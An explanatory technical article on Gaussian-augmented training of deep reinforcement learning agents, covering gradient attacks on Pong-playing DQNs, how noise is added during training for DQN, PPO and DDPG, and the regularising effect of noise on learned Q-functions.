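# Gaussian-Augmented Training of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents against Observation Perturbations

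## Attacks on what an agent observes, and the idea of training with noise

Gaussian-augmented training adds random Gaussian noise to everything a deep reinforcement learning agent observes while it learns. It is meant to produce agents that still act well when their sensors are poor or an attacker alters the readings. Some papers call the method GaussAug. A closely related method keeps adding noise after training, which makes it possible to prove limits on the damage an attacker can do.

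### The agent and its Q-function

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes its environment at each time step, picks an action and receives a reward, and the environment moves to a new state. The agent's policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. Training adjusts the policy to maximize the total reward over an episode, such as one game. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network either is the policy or computes the numbers that determine it.

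Pong, the Atari table-tennis game, is a standard small test. The agent moves a paddle up or down to meet a ball. It gains a point when the opponent misses and loses one when it misses, so its final score is between −21 and +21. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) gave their agents the last four screen frames in greyscale, shrunk to 84 × 84 pixels, with brightness rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A single frame would not show which way the ball is moving. Each observation is therefore 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 numbers.

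Many agents in this literature learn a Q-function. Q(s, a) is an estimate of the future reward that follows from taking action a in state s, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1. The true values satisfy

Q*(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · E[ max over a′ of Q*(s′, a′) ],

where R is the immediate reward and s′ the next state. A deep Q-network, or DQN, takes in an observation and puts out one Q-value per action. Training shrinks the squared gap between the two sides of the equation, on transitions sampled from a memory of past play, and the trained agent takes whichever action has the highest Q-value.

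That last step makes the agent vulnerable because the Q-values vary continuously with the observation, but the chosen action changes abruptly when one value overtakes another. An attacker can change the action without badly distorting the network's estimates, by shifting them just enough that the second-highest Q-value overtakes the highest at a moment when the choice matters.

### The true state stays, the observation moves

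In the attacks this literature studies, the attacker adds a perturbation δ to the agent's observation of the state s. The agent sees s + δ and takes the action a = π(s + δ), where π is its policy. The environment then transitions from the true state s, given a. In Pong, for example, the attacker changes the image the agent receives but not the ball, the paddles or the score.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) introduced the usual formal model of this setting, the state-adversarial Markov decision process, in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. They give the example of a car that hits a wall because its GPS position is slightly off, even though its planned route would be sensible from the reported position. They argue that the older theory of partially observable environments does not cover this case because it treats observation errors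 as draws from fixed probabilities, whereas an attacker chooses the worst error available.

The perturbations considered here change only the agent's observations. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026) still use this definition in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*. Some work called "robust reinforcement learning" instead concerns changes to the environment itself, such as a robot leg with a different mass, and *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) explicitly separates the two problems. Other researchers perturb the agent's actions.

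### Measuring a perturbation

If δ had no limit, the attacker could replace the screen with any picture, and no defence would help. So every analysis sets a limit ε on the size of δ, and the meaning of ε depends on how one measures that size.

The ℓ∞ norm of δ is the largest change to any single number in it. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length: square every change, add them up, take the square root. An ℓ∞ limit permits a faint change to every pixel and a strong change to none. An ℓ2 limit lets the attacker choose between many faint changes and a few strong ones. For an observation of d numbers the two are related by

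‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √d · ‖δ‖∞.

For the four-frame Pong input, d is 28,224 and √d is exactly 168. A common ℓ∞ limit is 1/255, which is one brightness level in an 8-bit image. If all 28,224 numbers change by 1/255, the ℓ2 length of the perturbation is 168/255, or about 0.66. But an ℓ2 limit of 0.66 also allows a single pixel to change by about two thirds of the range from black to white, which an ℓ∞ limit of 1/255 forbids.

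This arithmetic matters because papers on training often state ε in ℓ∞, while certificates based on Gaussian noise are most naturally stated in ℓ2. For example, a certificate might guarantee that a Pong agent's action cannot change under any perturbation of ℓ2 length up to 0.1. If an attacker can change every pixel, that guarantee covers only perturbations of ℓ∞ size up to 0.1/168, which is roughly 0.0006, or about a seventh of one brightness level.

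The ℓ2 length of a perturbation is also a poor guide to the harm it does. Independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ on each number has a length close to σ√d, so noise with σ = 1/255 is about as long as the attack that changes every number by the full 1/255. The attack does far more damage because of its direction.

A limit can also apply across time. Some authors allow δ up to ε at every step. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, instead give the attacker an episode budget B, the ℓ2 length of all the perturbations of the episode laid end to end as one long vector:

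√(‖δ₁‖₂² + ‖δ₂‖₂² + …) ≤ B.

An attacker who perturbs the observation by ε at each of H steps uses ε√H of such a budget, so 0.1 per step for 100 steps comes to B = 1. The attacker doesn't have to spread the budget evenly, and may use all of it on the few frames in which the ball is close to the agent's paddle.

### Two gradient attacks

Finding a harmful direction takes little computation. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) for image classifiers, and Huang and colleagues applied it to agents. Against a DQN, the method works as follows.

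1. Feed the current observation to the network and treat the action it prefers as the correct one. Convert the Q-values into probabilities with a softmax, since the bare choice of the highest value has a gradient of zero almost everywhere.
2. Compute a loss J that grows as the probability of the preferred action falls, and take its gradient with respect to the observation. The gradient records, pixel by pixel, whether brightening or darkening would raise the loss.
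3. Move every pixel by ε in the direction that raises it: δ = ε · sign(∇J).

The method treats the network as linear near the current input. Goodfellow and colleagues explained why this approximation is enough for an effective attack. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, the perturbation shifts the output by εmn. The shift grows in proportion to the number of inputs, which is large for an Atari screen, while the perturbation's ℓ∞ size stays at ε. Huang and colleagues found that ε = 0.001, a quarter of one brightness level, in many cases cut an agent's reward by half or more. When they limited the total size of the changes (the ℓ1 norm) instead of the largest change, the best attack on one Pong frame added a fake ball below the real one.

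Projected gradient descent (PGD) is an iterative version of FGSM. The attacker takes a small gradient step, projects δ back into the permitted set if it has moved outside, recomputes the gradient at the new point, and repeats. For an ℓ∞ limit, projection means clipping each coordinate to the range from −ε to ε; for an ℓ2 limit, it means shrinking δ to length ε. Repetition helps because the linear approximation behind FGSM holds only locally. *A study of natural robustness of deep reinforcement learning algorithms* (Liu, Lee and Sarkar, 2024) used 25 steps because further steps caused no significant additional loss of reward.

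Both attacks need the network's weights, which makes them white-box attacks. An attacker without the weights can train a separate agent on the same game, compute perturbations against that agent, and use them on the target. Huang and colleagues found that this black-box attack did less harm but still lowered the reward significantly in most games.

"Adaptive" has two meanings in this literature. An attacker may adapt to the defence, using knowledge of how the agent was trained and what protects it to design an attack for that agent. Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, cite several such attacks on defences that had looked good in experiments. They give these attacks as the reason to want proofs, which would end the cycle of new defences and new attacks. Kumar and colleagues use the word for an attacker that adapts within a single episode, choosing each perturbation based on the states,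 observations and actions so far. If the agent adds random noise to its observations as a defence, such an attacker can react to the effects of noise already drawn. Zhang and colleagues instead assume, for their analysis, that the attacker follows a fixed rule that always gives the same perturbation for the same state.

Even crude timing makes an attack more effective. In *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, Kos and Song (2017) perturbed Pong frames only when the agent's estimate of future reward was high, about 120 frames per episode. This did much more harm than perturbing every tenth frame, about 125 per episode.

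### From image classifiers to Pong

Training on perturbed inputs was first used to protect classifiers, and the early evidence on random noise was discouraging. Goodfellow and colleagues found that an ordinary network trained on handwritten digits misclassified 89.4% of images attacked with FGSM. Training on FGSM examples, an early form of adversarial training, reduced the error to 17.9%. As a control, they trained the same kind of network on images with random noise of the same maximum size, ε. The error was 86.2% when the noise added or subtracted ε at random at each pixel, and 90.4% when the noise was drawn uniformly between −ε and ε.

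They explain that zero-mean noise has, on average, a dot product of zero with any fixed direction, including the direction that would fool the network. Most noisy examples are therefore no harder than clean ones, and the network learns little from them about the rare direction that would fool it.

Kos and Song tried training a deep policy with noise. Their agent played Pong from single 42 × 42 greyscale frames and learned by A3C, which trains a policy network directly instead of choosing actions by Q-value. They first trained it on clean frames until it played optimally, then re-trained it with either FGSM perturbations or random noise added to every frame. After that they froze the agent and attacked it. Re-training on random noise gave it some resistance to FGSM, though they thought re-training on FGSM itself might work better. The noise was uniform rather than Gaussian, ranging from 0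 to a maximum β of 0.05 or 0.1. Its mean was therefore above zero, which made every frame slightly brighter overall.

Behzadan and Munir (2017), in *Whatever Does Not Kill Deep Reinforcement Learning, Makes It Stronger*, trained DQN agents on Pong and Breakout and began perturbing observations once the agents were playing close to their best. They perturbed each observation with a probability of 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 or 1, using FGSM with a maximum perturbation size of 0.004. This is adversarial training on a random subset of frames, with no random noise added to the observations.

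Wu and colleagues, who compare nine training methods including GaussAug, credit it to Kos and Song in their main text but to Behzadan and Munir in their appendix. Kos and Song have the better claim because they trained on random observation noise, but neither pair trained an agent on Gaussian noise in its observations. The name now describes the method Wu and colleagues used, which trains an otherwise standard DQN with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.005 on all frames throughout training. They chose 0.005 because it gave the best performance under attack among the values they tried.

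### Noise in training, noise in acting, noise on weights

Behzadan and Munir do use Gaussian noise, but the noise is on the network's weights. They compared ordinary DQN agents with agents built on NoisyNet, in which each weight is a learned mean plus random noise multiplied by a learned scale. The network draws fresh noise repeatedly during training, and the resulting variation in its behaviour replaces the occasional random actions that a DQN normally uses to explore. The noise is meant for exploration, and any effect on robustness is a by-product, although *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 survey of attacks and defences, lists this kind of weight noise under robust learning.

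Gaussian-augmented training adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ_train to the agent's observations only during training. The noise affects the weights the network learns. The trained agent then acts directly on the perturbed observation s + δ, and the procedure gives no bound on how much its Q-values can change between s and s + δ.

Adding noise to observations when the agent acts is separate from training with noise, and one can do it with a network trained without any. The agent draws Gaussian noise Δ with standard deviation σ and feeds s + δ + Δ to the network. Kumar and colleagues draw one sample per step, while Wu and colleagues average the Q-values over 10,000 samples when they certify single actions. In both cases, the network's inputs at a given state follow a Gaussian distribution, and the attack shifts its centre by ‖δ‖₂ without changing its shape. If that shift is small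 compared with σ, the distributions with and without the attack largely overlap, and randomised smoothing relies on the fact that no network, however it was trained, can then behave very differently on average across the two.

Of the three, only noise added to observations when the agent acts can support a certificate of this kind. Training noise is no longer present at that point. Weight noise can be (Wu and colleagues kept it on when they tested NoisyNet), but it does not blur the observation, so the attacked and clean inputs remain two distinct points and the overlap argument does not apply. Training noise is still useful alongside noise at the time of acting, because a network trained without noise may play badly when noise is added, and a proof that an attacker cannot make play much worse is of little use if the play is already bad.

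## How Gaussian noise is added during training

The simplest way to add the noise is to change the environment and leave the learning algorithm as it is. *Simple Noisy Environment Augmentation for Reinforcement Learning* (Khraishi and Okhrati, 2023) describes a set of wrappers, small programs that sit between the environment and the agent. One of them adds Gaussian noise to the observation before it reaches the agent, so the agent never receives the clean version.

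### The algorithm for a DQN

With such a wrapper, a DQN trains as follows. The network's weights are θ, and θ⁻ are the weights of the target network, an older copy that keeps the target steady between updates.

```
for each time step:
  1. observe     s
  2. add noise   o = s + σ_train · z,   z ~ N(0, I)
  3. act         a = a random action with small probability,
                     otherwise the action with the highest Q(o, a; θ)
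                 the environment returns reward r and next observation s′
                 o′ = s′ + σ_train · z′   (this is o at the next time step)
  4. store       (o, a, r, o′) in the replay memory
every few steps:
  5. sample      a batch of transitions (o, a, r, o′) from the memory
  6. target      y = r + γ · max over a′ of Q(o′, a′; θ⁻)
                 (y = r if the episode has ended)
  7. update      θ by a gradient step on (y − Q(o, a; θ))²
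now and then:    θ⁻ = θ
```

With σ_train = 0, the algorithm is an ordinary DQN. Wu and colleagues built their GaussAug agent on two standard refinements of DQN. Double DQN picks the next action in line 6 with θ and scores it with θ⁻, which reduces overestimation. Prioritised replay samples transitions with large errors more often. An unlucky noise draw also produces a large error, so prioritised replay can favour transitions in which the noise was most misleading.

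### Behaviour, memory and target

In line 3, the agent picks its action from the noisy observation o, so it visits the states a noisy agent would visit, including the difficult ones that follow a mistake. A designer could instead let the agent act on the clean state s and add noise only for the update. The memory then fills with better play, but the network can learn values that are too high.

Suppose that noise makes a ball just above the paddle look identical to a ball just below it. Each case is equally likely, moving towards the ball earns 1, and moving away earns 0. An agent that acts on clean frames nearly always moves the right way, so for this ambiguous observation the memory holds many cases of both "up, reward 1" and "down, reward 1". The network learns a value near 1 for both actions, although an agent that must choose from the noisy observation earns only 1/2 on average. The error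 arises because the recorded action depends on details of the true state that are missing from the noisy input. At σ_train = 0.005, few observations are this ambiguous and the effect should be tiny, but it grows with the noise.

Line 4 stores the noisy observation, so each transition keeps the same noise draw for as long as it stays in memory. How much this matters depends on how often the algorithm reuses a transition. In the Atari settings of Kumar and colleagues, the DQN samples 32 transitions for every four it adds, so it uses each one about 8 times. Their agent for CartPole, where the task is to balance a pole on a moving cart using a few physical measurements, makes 128 updates on batches of 1,024 after every 256 steps. It therefore uses each transition about 512 times, which is enough for a network to start fitting the particular noise draw.

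The alternative is to store s and s′ and draw new noise each time line 5 samples them, so the network gets a different noisy copy at every use. But a milder form of the ball problem returns, because the agent chose the stored action from another copy of the observation.

Storing clean frames also takes less space, because their pixels fit in the 8-bit integers that Atari replay memories usually use. Rounding noisy frames to that format can erase small noise. At σ_train = 0.001, the noise has a standard deviation of about a quarter of one brightness level, so rounding to the nearest level would erase it from 95% of the pixels.

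The target in line 6 uses the noisy observation o′. If it used the clean state s′ instead, it would be the value of continuing with noise-free observations from the next step on. For example, a robot might have to choose between a short path along a ledge and a longer one across open floor. The noisy target lowers the value of the ledge to account for falls that later noise will cause, so the agent learns to prefer the floor. If the trained agent will have clean sensors, this caution is unnecessary, and a clean target may work better.

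Pixels have a valid range, 0 to 1 after rescaling, and noise can push dark and bright pixels outside it. If the designer clips the result to this range, every negative draw on a black pixel becomes zero. The resulting noise has a mean of 0.4σ_train and a standard deviation of 0.58σ_train, so clipping slightly brightens black areas and weakens the noise there. Without clipping, the noise stays Gaussian, but the network receives pixel values that no real screen produces. Neither choice does much harm at small σ_train, provided the designer treats observations the same way when the agent acts. Physical measurements often have no natural limits, and those need no clipping.

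### Stacked frames

A Pong agent receives four frames at a time, so each frame reaches the network at four successive steps. Kumar and colleagues add noise to each frame once, when it first arrives, and keep that noise for as long as the frame stays in the stack. They apply the same rule to the attacker's perturbations, reasoning that an attacker may be able to alter what the agent observes but not its memory of earlier observations. In code, this requires applying the noise wrapper before the step that stacks the frames, because a wrapper applied afterwards would add new noise to each frame at every step.

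If the noise wrapper comes after frame stacking, every step adds new noise to the whole stack, so the agent receives four independent noisy copies of each frame over time. An agent with memory could average these copies, which would reduce the noise to σ_train/√4, half the nominal amount. A plain DQN cannot do this because it receives only one copy per decision, but it still benefits because an unlucky noise sample affects one decision instead of up to four in a row. Fresh noise is therefore easier to handle than persistent noise at the same σ_train. It is also a poor model of a faulty camera, because a camera's errors remain in the frame once it is captured.

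When the replay memory holds clean frames, persistent noise must be kept consistent between the stacks o and o′. The stacks share three of their four frames, so a transition covers five frames. The program has to draw one noise image for each of the five and build both stacks from the noisy frames. Separate draws for o and o′ would give each shared frame two different noisy versions.

### PPO and DDPG

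Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains a policy network directly. It collects a batch of experience with the current policy, makes a few passes over the batch, and then discards it. The bachelor's thesis *Evaluating and Enhancing the Robustness of Proximal Policy Optimization to Test-Time Corruptions* (Rodić, 2025) used batches of 2,048 steps and four passes for the basic agent. Each noise draw is therefore used at most four times, so redrawing it would help little.

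Redrawing would also interfere with the update. PPO weighs each recorded action by the ratio

r = π_new(a | o) / π_old(a | o),

and limits how far r can usefully move from 1, typically to between 0.8 and 1.2, so that no single update changes the policy too much. The ratio measures the change in the policy only if both probabilities refer to the same input. Suppose the policy gave "up" a probability of 0.9 on the original noisy observation and gives it 0.6 on a fresh noisy copy. Then r is 0.67 before the weights have changed at all. If "up" turned out worse than expected, PPO treats the policy as having already moved far enough away from it and makes no correction. The noisy observation therefore has to stay with its action and its old probability, which is what happens automatically with a wrapper.

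Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) handles continuous actions, such as how hard to accelerate. It trains two networks, an actor μ(o) that puts out the action and a critic Q(o, a) that scores it. The critic's target is

y = r + γ · Q(o′, μ(o′)),

with r again the reward and older copies of both networks on the right-hand side, and the actor's update raises Q(o, μ(o)). Noise can enter through either network. Kumar and colleagues trained both on noisy observations for their Mountain Car agent. Since only the actor is needed after training, a designer could also give the critic clean observations, though the critic would then score actions by information that the actor doesn't have. DDPG usually adds noise to the actions as well, for exploration, and Kumar and colleagues did so with a standard deviation of 0.5. That noise changes what the agent does and has nothing to do with σ_train.

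### Choosing σ_train

A value of σ_train can be interpreted only if the observation's units are known. Wu and colleagues rescaled pixels to run from 0 to 1, so their σ_train of 0.005 is about 1.3 brightness levels on the original 0 to 255 scale. Without rescaling, 0.005 would add almost no noise.

Physical measurements are harder because they come in different units. CartPole reports the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. An episode ends when the cart is 2.4 units from the centre or the pole leans by 12 degrees (0.21 radians). Noise with σ_train = 0.1 on every feature therefore has a standard deviation equal to 4% of the position limit but nearly half of the angle limit. Wu and colleagues did not rescale the features of CartPole or of Highway, a driving simulation. Highway represents each vehicle as a row of two positions, two velocities and a constant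 1, and noise with the same σ is added to all five. Dividing each feature by its typical spread before adding noise makes the noise comparable across features, but any perturbation size stated afterwards is then in the rescaled units.

Researchers have also chosen σ_train by different criteria, which partly explains why their values differ so much. Wu and colleagues chose the value that performed best under attack. Rodić trained three CartPole agents at each of six values from 0 to 0.5 and compared their average returns when evaluated without noise. Agents trained at 0.1 had the highest average, ahead of those trained without noise. Rodić's thesis later gives the value used in the final runs as 0.1 in one place and 0.2 in another. Kumar and colleagues intended to keep the noise on when the agent acts, so they trained a separate agent at every noise level they planned to use, up to 0.8 on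 CartPole, instead of looking for a best value.

Khraishi and Okhrati add a second setting, the noise rate p. The wrapper adds noise at each step with probability p and otherwise passes the clean observation through. The average squared noise is p·σ_train², so it is the same for σ_train = 1 with p = 0.01 as for σ_train = 0.1 with p = 1. In the first case, though, the agent gets mostly clean observations and an occasional very noisy one.

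### Raising the noise gradually

An agent that can't yet play learns slowly from noisy observations, so several researchers start with little noise and increase it during training. Khraishi and Okhrati credit the idea of a noise rate to Mandlekar and colleagues, who raised the rate during training to help the policy converge. Worst-case training uses a similar schedule. Wu and colleagues tested a version of RadialRL, a worst-case method, that increased the perturbation size linearly from 0 to 1/255.

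The most direct recent comparison comes from imaging. In *Bayesian Sequential Optimal Experimental Design for Single-Pixel Imaging using Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent learns which measurements to take, and the measurements are noisy. One version trained at the full noise level σ throughout. The other used

σ_train(i) = σ · i / N

in episode i of N. At σ = 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 alike, the rising schedule learned faster from about episode 15,000 onwards. The two agents did not get the same amount of noise, however. Over a linear schedule the average squared noise is only a third of its final value, so part of the advantage may come simply from having cleaner data to learn from.

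A fixed schedule can still rise too fast or too slowly for a given agent. *Learning to Act under Noise* (2026) instead increases noise based on the agent's progress. Training runs each task several times, at first without noise. When the performance gap between clean and noisy runs falls below a threshold, the share of noisy runs increases by a fixed amount. Its agents are language models and its noise consists of ambiguous requests and faulty tool results, but the rule would work unchanged for σ_train.

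*Distributionally Robust Self Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adapts a different quantity, the radius of the set of possible environments the agent is trained to withstand. Its tests include Gaussian noise on every state dimension, and one of its baselines trains at a fixed, high radius to show the instability or excessive caution that can result without a curriculum. This evidence makes a gradual start look sensible for learning speed and stability, but none of these three works tests whether a rising σ_train makes the agent harder to attack than a constant one does.

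### The price in clean reward

Khraishi and Okhrati measured how much training with noise lowers an agent's performance when it is tested without noise. They trained agents on five simulated-robot tasks for a million steps. The table gives average returns over five runs for soft actor-critic (SAC), which, like DDPG, trains an actor and a critic from a replay memory.

| Training noise | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Humanoid | Walker2d |
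| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | 9,515 | 2,928 | 4,072 | 4,767 |
| σ_train = 0.001, every step | 11,170 | 3,556 | 5,464 | 4,457 |
| σ_train = 1, 1% of steps | 9,141 | 1,589 | 5,385 | 3,568 |
| σ_train = 1, 10% of steps | 4,694 | 401 | 1,041 | 482 |
| σ_train = 1, every step | 108 | 234 | 266 | 257 |

Noise of 1 on every step ruins the agent's performance, as expected on HalfCheetah, where the joint angles mostly stay within about one radian of zero. The agents in the 10% row lost between half and 90% of their reward, even though nine in ten of their training observations were clean, as in the test. The occasional noisy step must therefore have damaged the learning itself. One likely cause is the target in line 6, which spreads a badly wrong value at one observation to the observations before it.

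The damage also depends on the algorithm. With noise of 1 on every step, SAC lost 97% of its reward on average across the five tasks, TD3 (an improved version of DDPG) lost 92%, and PPO lost 55%. PPO relies less on its own value estimates as targets, which may protect it. It also had less reward to lose, scoring 1,686 on HalfCheetah without noise, compared with 9,515 for SAC. TD3 was the most sensitive to rare noise, losing a third of its reward on average when only one step in a hundred was noisy.

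The gains at σ_train = 0.001 are tempting, but I would be slow to believe them if they rested on these runs alone.

On Humanoid, the SAC runs without noise had a standard deviation of 1,913. Adding the same small noise to half of the steps gave 4,625 ± 1,825, hardly better than no noise. With five runs per setting, one or two failed runs can produce differences of this size, and Khraishi and Okhrati warn that the variability makes firm conclusions difficult. Their tables include no Gaussian noise settings between 0.001 and 1, so they don't show where in that range the losses begin.

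Training can also be unstable. On the Atari game Freeway, Kumar and colleagues found it so erratic that they trained five agents at each noise level and kept the one with the best validation score. In all their tasks, they also kept the best version of the agent from each run instead of the last. Both are reasonable ways to get a good agent, but the resulting scores come from the best run, so a single run at the same σ_train will probably score lower.

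### A partially observed problem

Adding noise changes the problem the agent has to solve. Without noise, the CartPole observation is the complete state, and nothing from the past could improve the choice of action. With noise, many states could lie behind the same observation o. The squared error in line 7 is smallest when

Q(o, a) = E[ y | o, a ],

the average of the target over all those states, weighted by how probable each is given o and a. This averaging tends to flatten the Q-function. It also means that the Bellman equation for true states no longer describes what the network learns.

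The theory of partially observable environments covers training with Gaussian noise, because the observation errors come from a fixed distribution, N(0, σ_train²I). An attacker's perturbations do not come from a fixed distribution, so Gaussian-augmented training prepares the agent for a related but different problem.

In a partially observed problem, the best action generally depends on the history of observations. If a quantity stays still, the average of n independent readings has an error of σ_train/√n. If it moves, old readings still help, but the agent has to combine them with what it has learned about the movement. A stack of frames gives the agent a short history to use. However, when Kumar and colleagues trained CartPole agents on one frame and on five, they found that among agents trained without noise, the five-frame version was much more vulnerable to attack. They suspect that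 having 20 input numbers instead of four makes the Q-network more complex and easier to mislead.

A recurrent network can keep a longer memory. Rodić added an LSTM, a layer that carries information from step to step, to PPO and compared it with ordinary PPO. Both agents were trained without noise, then tested with and without Gaussian noise. On CartPole, the recurrent agent scored 229 points lower without noise and 259 lower at σ = 0.2, but 121 higher at σ = 0.4 and 132 higher at σ = 0.5. On Highway, it also scored lower at σ = 0.2, but higher from σ = 0.3.

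Ordinary PPO fell from nearly 500 to about 160 on CartPole over that range, so the recurrent agent must have started near 270 and ended near 290. Its return hardly depended on the noise. It may have filtered the noise well, or it may never have learned to use precise readings. The low starting score suggests that the second explanation is at least partly right. The LSTM had only 10 units, and training lasted 100,000 steps.

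Rodić also trained a recurrent agent with noise, the combination recommended on theoretical grounds. It is unclear how well this agent performed, because the thesis's rankings conflict. In the results section, it ranks first on Highway and close behind the noise-free recurrent agent on CartPole, but in the conclusion, the agent with training noise and no memory ranks first in both. The ranking measure also favours agents with low clean returns, because it divides each agent's average return by its own clean return.

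## What noise does to the learned policy, and why no guarantee follows

For small noise, one can calculate how training on noisy observations flattens the Q-function. This flattening may make the agent harder to attack, but the calculation describes the agent's behaviour only on average over random noise.

### A penalty on steep Q-values

Take one observation s, one action and a fixed target y. Write Q(s) for the network's value and e = y − Q(s) for its error. Training adds the noise σz, where z has independent standard Gaussian coordinates and σ stands for σ_train. For small σ, a Taylor expansion gives

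Q(s + σz) ≈ Q(s) + σ z·∇Q + ½σ² zᵀ(∇²Q)z,

where ∇Q is the gradient at s and ∇²Q is the matrix of second derivatives. Subtracting this from y, squaring, and dropping all terms beyond σ² leaves

(y − Q(s + σz))² ≈ e² − 2σe z·∇Q + σ²(z·∇Q)² − σ²e zᵀ(∇²Q)z.

Now average over the noise. The coordinates of z have mean zero, so the term in σ vanishes. They are independent with variance 1, so (z·∇Q)² averages to ‖∇Q‖², and zᵀ(∇²Q)z averages to the sum of the diagonal second derivatives, written tr(∇²Q). The expected loss is therefore

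e² + σ²‖∇Q‖² − σ² e·tr(∇²Q).

The term e² is the loss without noise. The term σ²‖∇Q‖² is the variance of the network's output under noise, and it penalises Q-values that change steeply with the observation. The curvature term arises because noise shifts the average output by ½σ²·tr(∇²Q). If Q(s) is too low and the Q-function curves upwards around s, noisy copies of s have higher values on average, which brings the average output closer to the target and reduces the loss. If it curves downwards instead, the loss increases. Because the curvature term can either raise or lower the loss, it is not a penalty in the usual sense.

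Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, showed that the curvature term drops out for a supervised network at the minimum of its loss. A sufficiently flexible network outputs the average target for each input there, apart from a difference of order σ². The average of e is then also of order σ², which makes the curvature term of order σ⁴, too small to matter. Individual targets can still lie far from the output, since only their average has to match. What remains is the ordinary squared error plus σ²‖∇Q‖². This is a form of Tikhonov regularisation, which makes a fitted function smoother by penalising its derivatives. (Bishop's printed formula gives the curvature term half the weight that a direct expansion gives, but the conclusion is the same because the term disappears.)

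The penalty is weak at the noise levels used for Atari. Suppose σ = 0.005 and the gradient has length 10, so a step of 0.1 in the steepest direction changes the Q-value by 1. The penalty is then 0.0025, the same amount that a prediction error of 0.05 adds to the loss. Training will keep a gradient this steep even if it improves the predictions only slightly.

The penalty also only partly matches what an attacker exploits. It is an average over the states the agent visits, so Q-values can still be very steep at a few of them. It applies to the Q-value of the action the agent took, whereas an attack depends on the gap between the Q-values of two actions. The agent tries the second-best action only when it explores. A smaller gradient doesn't necessarily help. If training halves every Q-value, all gradients halve, but so do the gaps between actions, and an attacker needs the same perturbation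 as before.

### When the target is an estimate

A DQN's target y is not fixed, because the DQN computes it from the next noisy observation o′ using θ⁻, the older copy of the network. As long as θ⁻ stays unchanged and the noise in o′ is independent of the noise in o, the derivation still holds with the average of y as the target. The noise in y only adds variance that the current weights cannot affect. But Bishop's argument for dropping the curvature term requires the network to reach the minimum for its current target, and a DQN usually replaces θ⁻ before that happens.

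When frames are stacked and each keeps its noise, o and o′ share three noisy frames. To first order, the penalty is then the variance of the difference between the target and the output, instead of the variance of the output alone. The network can reduce this penalty by responding to the shared noise as the target does, so the pressure to ignore the noise is weaker.

The maximum in the target causes a different problem, because it can be too high even when the estimates are right on average. If two actions are both worth 5 and the network estimates them at 6 and 4, the estimates average 5 but their maximum is 6. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) proved in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* that if k actions have the same true value, and the errors in their estimates sum to zero with a mean square of C, the maximum is too high by at least √(C/(k − 1)). For independent errors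 spread uniformly between −c and c, the average excess is c(k − 1)/(k + 1), which is a third of c for two actions and 82% of c for ten.

Noise in o′ can introduce such errors. Consider two actions whose gap averages m and varies under noise with a standard deviation of τ. If the variation is Gaussian, the expected maximum exceeds the larger of the two average values by

τ·φ(m/τ) − m·Φ(−m/τ),

where φ is the standard Gaussian density and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below x. For a tie, the excess is 0.40τ. If noise reverses the order of the actions 1% of the time, it is only 0.0034τ. The bias is therefore concentrated in states where the actions are nearly tied.

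Some of this excess may be legitimate. If Q(o′, a′) were exactly the expected reward given the noisy observation, its maximum would be the reward an agent with noisy sensors can expect to earn. The excess is a bias only where the Q-values vary with the noise for reasons unrelated to the true state. At σ_train = 0.005, the noisy screen nearly always reveals the true state, so most of the variation is probably error.

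An overestimate also affects earlier states, because their targets include it. Van Hasselt and colleagues point out that errors usually differ between states and actions, so they can change the agent's preferences, whereas an equal rise in all values would not. They compared the Q-values of ordinary DQN agents with the rewards those agents earned in six Atari games. The Q-values were consistently too high, and in the two games with the most extreme overestimates, scores dropped when the overestimation began.

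Double DQN, on which Wu and colleagues built their noise-trained agent, only partly corrects overestimation, according to *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025). It probably helps even less against observation noise, because θ⁻ is an older copy of θ and both networks receive the same o′. Noise that inflates an action's value in one network is likely to inflate it in the other. Giving each network its own noisy copy of s′ would make their errors less alike, but requires storing clean frames.

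### Random noise against a chosen direction

Suppose the agent prefers action a₁ at s, with a₂ second, and the gap between their Q-values is m. Suppose also that the gap is linear near s, with gradient w:

gap(s + δ) = m + w·δ.

The agent switches to a₂ when the gap becomes negative. Under Gaussian noise, w·δ is itself Gaussian with standard deviation σ‖w‖, so noise flips the action with probability

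p = Φ(−m/(σ‖w‖)).

An ℓ2 attacker instead points δ directly against w, which lowers the gap by ε‖w‖. The action flips once ε exceeds r = m/‖w‖, the distance from s to the boundary between the two actions. Combining the two results gives

r = −σ·Φ⁻¹(p).

If noise with σ = 0.005 flips the action 1% of the time, the distance r is 2.33 × 0.005, or about 0.0116. The noise vector for a four-frame Pong input is typically about 0.84 long, 72 times r, yet 99% of draws leave the action unchanged because only the part of the noise along w, the harmful direction, matters. That part is typically 0.005 in size, so a typical noise vector is within half a degree of perpendicular to w.

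An ℓ∞ attack of 1/255 can have an ℓ2 length of up to 0.66, which is 57 times the distance needed to flip the action, but how much of that length is useful depends on w. The attack lowers the gap by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of w's coordinates. If the gap depended on a single pixel, the attack would be equivalent to an ℓ2 step of only 1/255 = 0.0039 and would fail. With equal weights on k pixels, it is equivalent to a step of √k/255, which is enough to flip the action once k reaches 9. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) also uses the ratio of ‖w‖₁ to ‖w‖ in its analysis of linear classifiers.

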